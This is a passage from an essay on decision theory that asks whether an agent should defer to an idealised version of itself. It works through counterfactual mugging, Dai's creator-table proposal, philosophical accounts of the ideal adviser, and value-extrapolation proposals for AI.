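Under Geometric UDT, if she counts "the coin is fair" as one hypothesis, a policy of paying gains her $4,950 a week on average under that hypothesis, so she pays. If she counts "heads" and "tails" as separate hypotheses, paying makes her worse off under "tails", so she refuses. Weighting each hypothesis by its probability, as Demski suggests, makes the method less sensitive to how she divides her prior, but it doesn't help here, because she still gains nothing under "tails".

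## Can an agent justify deferring to an idealised version of itself?

An agent with a poor prior, or with little time to think, might do better by deferring to someone who could choose well. Dai proposed such a rule for machines in the comments to *Towards a New Decision Theory*. When the machine receives an input, it works out which response its creator would have listed for it, if the creator had had enough time and computing power to write a table of the best response to every input. The machine then gives that response.

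### The creator's table

Dai came to the idea through a puzzle. Omega asks two people to each build a machine. The machines will face Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging separately, then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each builder receives whatever her machine wins. Dai thought human players would defect in the last game and therefore want their machines to defect too, even if this meant adding an exception to TDT or UDT. He disliked exceptions, and noticed that a machine following its creator's table needs none. It pays Omega in counterfactual mugging, because paying had the higher expected value when the creator wrote the code, and it defects against the other machine.

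Some readers replied that two builders who reason well will probably reach the same conclusion, so their choices are linked and they could cooperate. Dai answered that if everyone built cooperative machines, anyone who built a defecting one would take everyone else's money.

Another reader showed that the machine's choice depends on its creator's own decision theory. Suppose she follows CDT, and Omega forecast what her machine would do before she began writing its code. She reasons that her code can't change the forecast, so she enters "refuse" in the table, and the machine keeps its $100. Dai accepted this. He conjectured that a machine whose creator followed TDT would behave like a TDT agent, while one whose creator followed CDT would take one box in Newcomb's problem but defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The second machine is much like Son of CDT. Dai thought it would do at least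 as well as a TDT machine in the same world if nobody could tell the two apart. But he thought a world full of such machines would do worse than a world full of TDT machines.

A machine's creator may also have a creator. The same reader suspected that the machine should then use the beliefs of whoever started the chain, and pointed out that an agent's past selves are in a sense the creators of her present self. On that view, Dai's rule applies to any agent. An agent who follows it does what an earlier self would have instructed her to do if that self had had time to consider every case.

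### Three selves who disagree

Dai's imagined creator is an earlier self who also has unlimited time to think. An agent could instead imagine two separate selves, one earlier and one with unlimited time to think, and add a third who knows every relevant fact. The table, reconstructed from cases in the literature, shows that these three selves give different advice.

| Case | Her earlier self | A self who has reasoned for longer | A fully informed self |
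|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's coin has come up tails | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Omega's offer depends on whether 123 × 456 is odd | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| A glass that she takes for gin holds petrol | Drink | Drink | Leave it |

The earlier self has not yet done any arithmetic. The self who has reasoned for longer has done the multiplication, but knows no more about coins or glasses than the agent did before Omega spoke to her. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, uses Bernard Williams's petrol case to explain why people don't always have a reason to do what they currently want.

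In counterfactual mugging, a policy of following the fully informed self is worth nothing. Omega predicts what the agent would do on tails, where her fully informed self would know how the coin had landed and tell her to refuse, so Omega gives her nothing on heads. Asking for a whole policy instead of one action doesn't help, because someone who knows the coin landed tails also knows that a policy of paying can only lose her $100. A policy of following the self who has reasoned for longer is worth $4,950, the same as a policy of paying.

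She therefore needs a self who reasons better than she does but ignores the facts that the best policy ignores. The result of the toss is one of those facts, because what she would do on tails affects what she gets on heads. But the best policy is to use anything she can find out about the petrol, because nobody filled the glass based on a forecast of whether she would drink.

Even in the glass example, thinking about a fully informed self can mislead her. Suppose a drink of gin is worth $5 to her, drinking petrol would do her $1,000 worth of harm, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that the glass holds petrol. A fully informed self would probably tell her to drink, since the glass probably holds gin. But drinking has an expected value of 0.95 × $5 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$45.25, so a self who had only her evidence and reasoned well would tell her to leave the glass alone.

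### The case for deferring

An argument for a standing policy of deference can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Given the agent's prior and her aims, some policy is best, although she may not have worked out which.
2. A self with the same prior and aims, and much longer to think, would be more likely to find it.
3. If she can estimate what that self would choose, she will do better on average by following the estimate than by acting on her first thoughts.
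4. This applies to games she has never thought of, including those in which she can no longer benefit by the time she hears of them.
5. So she should adopt a policy of following the estimate, and act on it when such a game arrives.

The first two steps restate Dai's proposal, and the others go beyond it. MacAskill would reject the last step because it has the agent act on a policy that can now only leave her worse off. Schmied's great commitment has a similar form, but it doesn't specify who judges what it would have been good to commit to.

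The third step holds only if her estimate is good enough, and how good it has to be depends on the stakes. Against a blackmailer like Schmied's, a policy of refusing saves her $89 on average if he predicts with 99% accuracy who will pay, but costs her $900 if he sends the same letter to everybody. Suppose she estimates that her idealised self, after thinking carefully about what she has heard of him, would refuse. If this estimate identifies the better policy with probability q, following it beats paying when

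89q > 900(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 91%. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying that turned out to be a mistake would cost her only $50 on average, and one that turned out to be right would gain her $4,950. There, a 1% chance of being right is enough.

The estimate also has to be quick. If she spent $10 worth of time on the blackmailer, q would have to be above 92%. She can't run her idealised self to find out what it would choose, but people can often foresee the result of a long calculation without doing all of it. The case for paying Omega takes one line of arithmetic. Bias may be a greater danger than lost time, because someone with $100 in her hand will find it easy to believe that a wiser self would keep it.

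Finally, the idealised self must want what the agent wants. This is easy to assume when the question is how to get money, but much harder when the idealised self has changed a lot.

### Omega predicts the actual agent

Omega forecasts what the actual agent will do. If her idealised self would pay and she wouldn't, she gets nothing on heads. Suppose she follows the ideal policy with probability r, and that on heads Omega gives her the $10,000 with that same probability. Her expected gain is

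0.5 × r × $10,000 − 0.5 × r × $100 = $4,950 × r

A stricter Omega might reward only those who are certain to pay. Partial compliance would then be worse than none.

| How often she follows the ideal policy | Omega rewards her in proportion | Omega rewards only certain payers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $0 |
| Half the time | $2,475 | −$25 |
| 90% of the time | $4,455 | −$45 |
| Always | $4,950 | $4,950 |

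If someone accepts the argument for deference but plans to start deferring next year, her r is zero in every game she plays this year. Unless something changes by then, she is making the same exception as the hitchhiker who doesn't pay this driver but resolves to pay the next one.

However, an agent doesn't have to be wise to benefit. Omega responds to what she would do, so an agent who pays because of a muddled argument can expect to gain as much as one who has proved that paying is best.

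### Advice and example

Philosophers have mostly used idealised selves for another purpose, to explain what is good for a person. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that someone's good is whatever he would want his actual self to pursue if he had complete and vivid knowledge of his situation and reasoned without error. The reference to his actual self is important, as an example from an essay co-written by the LessWrong user crazy88 shows. A woman wants to see a film, so it would be good for her to look up the times. A fully informed version of her already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but would still advise her to do it.

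Railton and Michael Smith introduced the distinction between treating an idealised self as an example to copy and treating it as an adviser. Tubert illustrates it with a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake her opponent's hand, but if the actual player walked over, she would not be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent in the face with her racquet. Her rational self gives her a reason to walk over if she treats it as an example, but a reason to leave the court and calm down if she treats it as an adviser who knows what she is like.

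The alcoholic who likes her local bar is in a similar position. According to cohesive decision theory, she should go, as if she could imitate an ideal version of herself who would go and not drink, but an adviser who expected her to drink would tell her to stay home.

Advice can also take account of the pain of self-control. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, and who would get more pleasure in the long run from an apple than from a chocolate. An ideal version of him eats the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate very tempting, and if resisting it would be painful enough, his adviser would let him have it.

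Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, disputes that advice is the better model. He argues that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's cases, and that if reasons depend on advice, they lose the connection with motivation that both models were supposed to explain.

An adviser who takes the agent as she is still has to know which of her desires to leave alone. Tubert holds fixed what the agent is capable of and the desires that don't rest on other desires. A craving for a gin and tonic is therefore fixed, but the wish to drink from this particular glass isn't, because it rests on the craving and a false belief. The same test is useful to an agent facing Omega. Her wish to be richer stays fixed, but her wish to keep this $100 depends on it, so her adviser may use the first wish to correct the second.

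Railton's adviser would still tell her to keep the money, because he knows her circumstances, including that the coin fell tails. Railton was not writing about predictors, so this isn't an objection to him. She could let a fully informed self decide what is worth wanting and a less informed self decide which policy to follow in pursuing it.

### Can there be a fully informed adviser?

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that such accounts are unworkable. One of his objections, as crazy88's essay explains, is that a person's outlook changes over time, so her idealised self at forty may give different advice from her idealised self at sixty. It seems arbitrary to prefer either.

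Other objections concern the adviser's knowledge. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. If he stayed sane, he might be so used to perfection that he saw the ordinary life of the person he advises as most people would see life after severe brain damage, and concluded that she would be better off dead.

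Connie Rosati raised two further problems in an article that Norlin (1995) reviewed. First, to understand how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser needs empathy, but if the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Second, her adviser must be able to appreciate what it is like to live both as a sympathetic person and as an obtuse one. Rosati doubts that anyone so changeable would have enough personality left to prefer one life to the other. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her objections don't apply to theories that idealise a person less, for example by supposing that she knows everything she is capable of knowing.

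Most of these difficulties matter little for an agent deciding whether to pay Omega. Her adviser must understand probability well but need not have lived every possible life. Sobel's point about changes over time does apply to her, because her selves before and after the coin toss give opposite advice.

David Enoch asked the more basic question of why anyone should idealise at all. It makes sense to put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, fresh batteries wouldn't make it more accurate. Enoch thinks the same is true of theories on which a person's desires make things good for her. If nothing is good for her until she desires it, he sees no reason to prefer an ideal self's desires to her actual ones.

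Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealising and compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that she finds out what each one is really like. They don't need to assume beforehand that one flavour is better. An idealised self similarly has an accurate idea of what it is choosing between.

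An agent who already has a prior and settled aims has a simpler answer to Enoch's question. There is a fact about which policy has the highest expected value by that prior, and more time to think makes her more likely to identify that policy. The question becomes difficult again if the extra thinking would change her aims, because there may then be no fact for her idealised self to get right.

### When reflection changes the aims

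Yudkowsky faced this difficulty in 2004, when he proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, where those wishes would agree. Yudkowsky needed a way for an AI to find out what people value. crazy88 points out that such a method can be useful without being perfect, whereas a definition of value has to be right in every case.

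The essay considers a version in which an AI simulates many possible developments of one person, starting from different times in her life, and has them vote and trade. This parliament can combine their different views without any member having to live several lives and forget them. However, the members might vote for her death. If most of the lives she might lead would drive her mad, mad members would also control a parliament selected at random.

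The philosopher Nick Bostrom called strategies like this "indirect normativity" because the designers specify a procedure for finding the right aims instead of listing the aims themselves. In 2012, Christiano worked out a more formal version, which defines an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after deliberating in a simulated environment with enormous computing power. The AI couldn't run that deliberation, so it would have to estimate the result, like the agent with the blackmailer.

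These proposals specify what an agent should aim for, but not how it should choose when someone is predicting its choice. An AI with perfectly extrapolated aims could still refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands tails if it followed CDT or EDT.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that an idealised self can settle even a person's aims. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light off tiny mirrors. This self can't explain the appeal to him, but insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this self has found something precious or gone badly wrong.

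More information doesn't obviously help a person decide which idealised version of herself to trust. She might end up with different values depending on the order in which she read the same books. She might know that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods, and have to decide whether an ideal version of her would have read it. If she lets her idealised self choose the method of idealisation, almost any method will pass, because someone who likes how a process changed them will tend to approve of the process. Carlsmith concludes that a person can consult as many imagined selves as she likes but has to choose which to trust, and that she partly creates her values by choosing.

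The problem would be smaller if all ideal reasoners agreed. Smith argued in 1994 that they would, but he now thinks his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each carefully consider the other's premises and find satisfying grounds to reject them. Smith sees no way to tell which of them is the ideal reasoner without first assuming what is desirable. He has since argued from the nature of agency that all ideal agents would at least want everyone to be able to pursue their aims, and would want not to interfere with that pursuit. Ideal agents who shared these desires could still disagree about much else.

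An agent therefore has reason to idealise herself only as much as her problem requires. A version of her with a calculator and a spare afternoon to think almost certainly shares her aims and can advise her about Omega. Carlsmith likewise finds it easier to trust an imagined version of himself who can go anywhere and look at anything but is not much cleverer than he is.

### Earlier selves, later selves and outsiders

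Some of the selves an agent might follow are her own at other times. A later self usually knows more. Suppose $100 is in one of two boxes and she will find out tomorrow which one. If she chooses today she can expect $50, and if she leaves the choice until tomorrow she gets $100. More generally, if V(a) is the value that her later self will put on action a,

E[max over a of V(a)] ≥ max over a of E[V(a)]

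The left side is what she expects from letting her later self choose, and the right side is the best she can do by picking an action now.

This favours waiting only if an action is worth as much when her later self chooses it as when she commits to it today. In Chicken, the other driver may see that she has thrown her steering wheel out of the window but be unable to predict what she would decide later, so she does better to commit now. She also has reason not to wait if, like the alcoholic, she expects her later self to misjudge the options.

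UDT1.01 combines the two considerations. When the agent thinks about other possible situations, she consults the latest self who could still have made a commitment without knowing how things would turn out. When an action affects how others treated her in the past, she uses the beliefs of the self they were dealing with. For the hitchhiker, this is the self in the desert who needs a ride.

If Omega's offer depends on a digit of pi, the self who would have benefited is in a world where that digit is different. There may be no fact about what the agent would believe in such a world, and a self there could never have made a commitment on the actual agent's behalf. These are reasons against consulting that self, even though doing so might seem fairer.

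On the more general view Nesov has suggested, an agent who judges a policy without using some of what she knows in effect turns into a different, more ignorant agent. She could instead stay as she is and follow a policy that the other agent chooses. She has to decide how much that agent should know, because one that knows too little couldn't work out a usable policy. Nesov allows that instead of a version of her, it could be a moral principle or the knowledge she shares with somebody else, as long as it takes the form of an agent.

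In counterfactual mugging, the self who sees heads and the self who sees tails could both follow an outside agent who knows only that the coin is fair. Two drivers playing Chicken could likewise follow an outside agent who knows only what they both know. If that agent told them both to yield, they would get 3 each, even if their own priors would have led them to crash. But the drivers would first have to agree on which agent to follow, and they may not be able to if they disagree about what counts as bullying.

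Nesov also requires her to choose the outside agent based on its characteristics, before she looks at its policy. If she looks first and follows only the advice she approves of, she is using her own judgement, and a predictor will treat her as an agent that does so.

Her choice of adviser therefore depends on when she makes it. Before Omega examines her, she would choose an adviser who will ignore the result of the toss. A CDT or EDT agent who first thinks of deferring after tails will choose one who tells her to keep her money, just as she would leave this game out of Schmied's great commitment. She can't settle the matter by asking the advisers, because each would recommend itself. Deferring can help her find a better policy than she could find alone, but it doesn't give her a reason to follow that policy after tails unless she already accepted such a reason.
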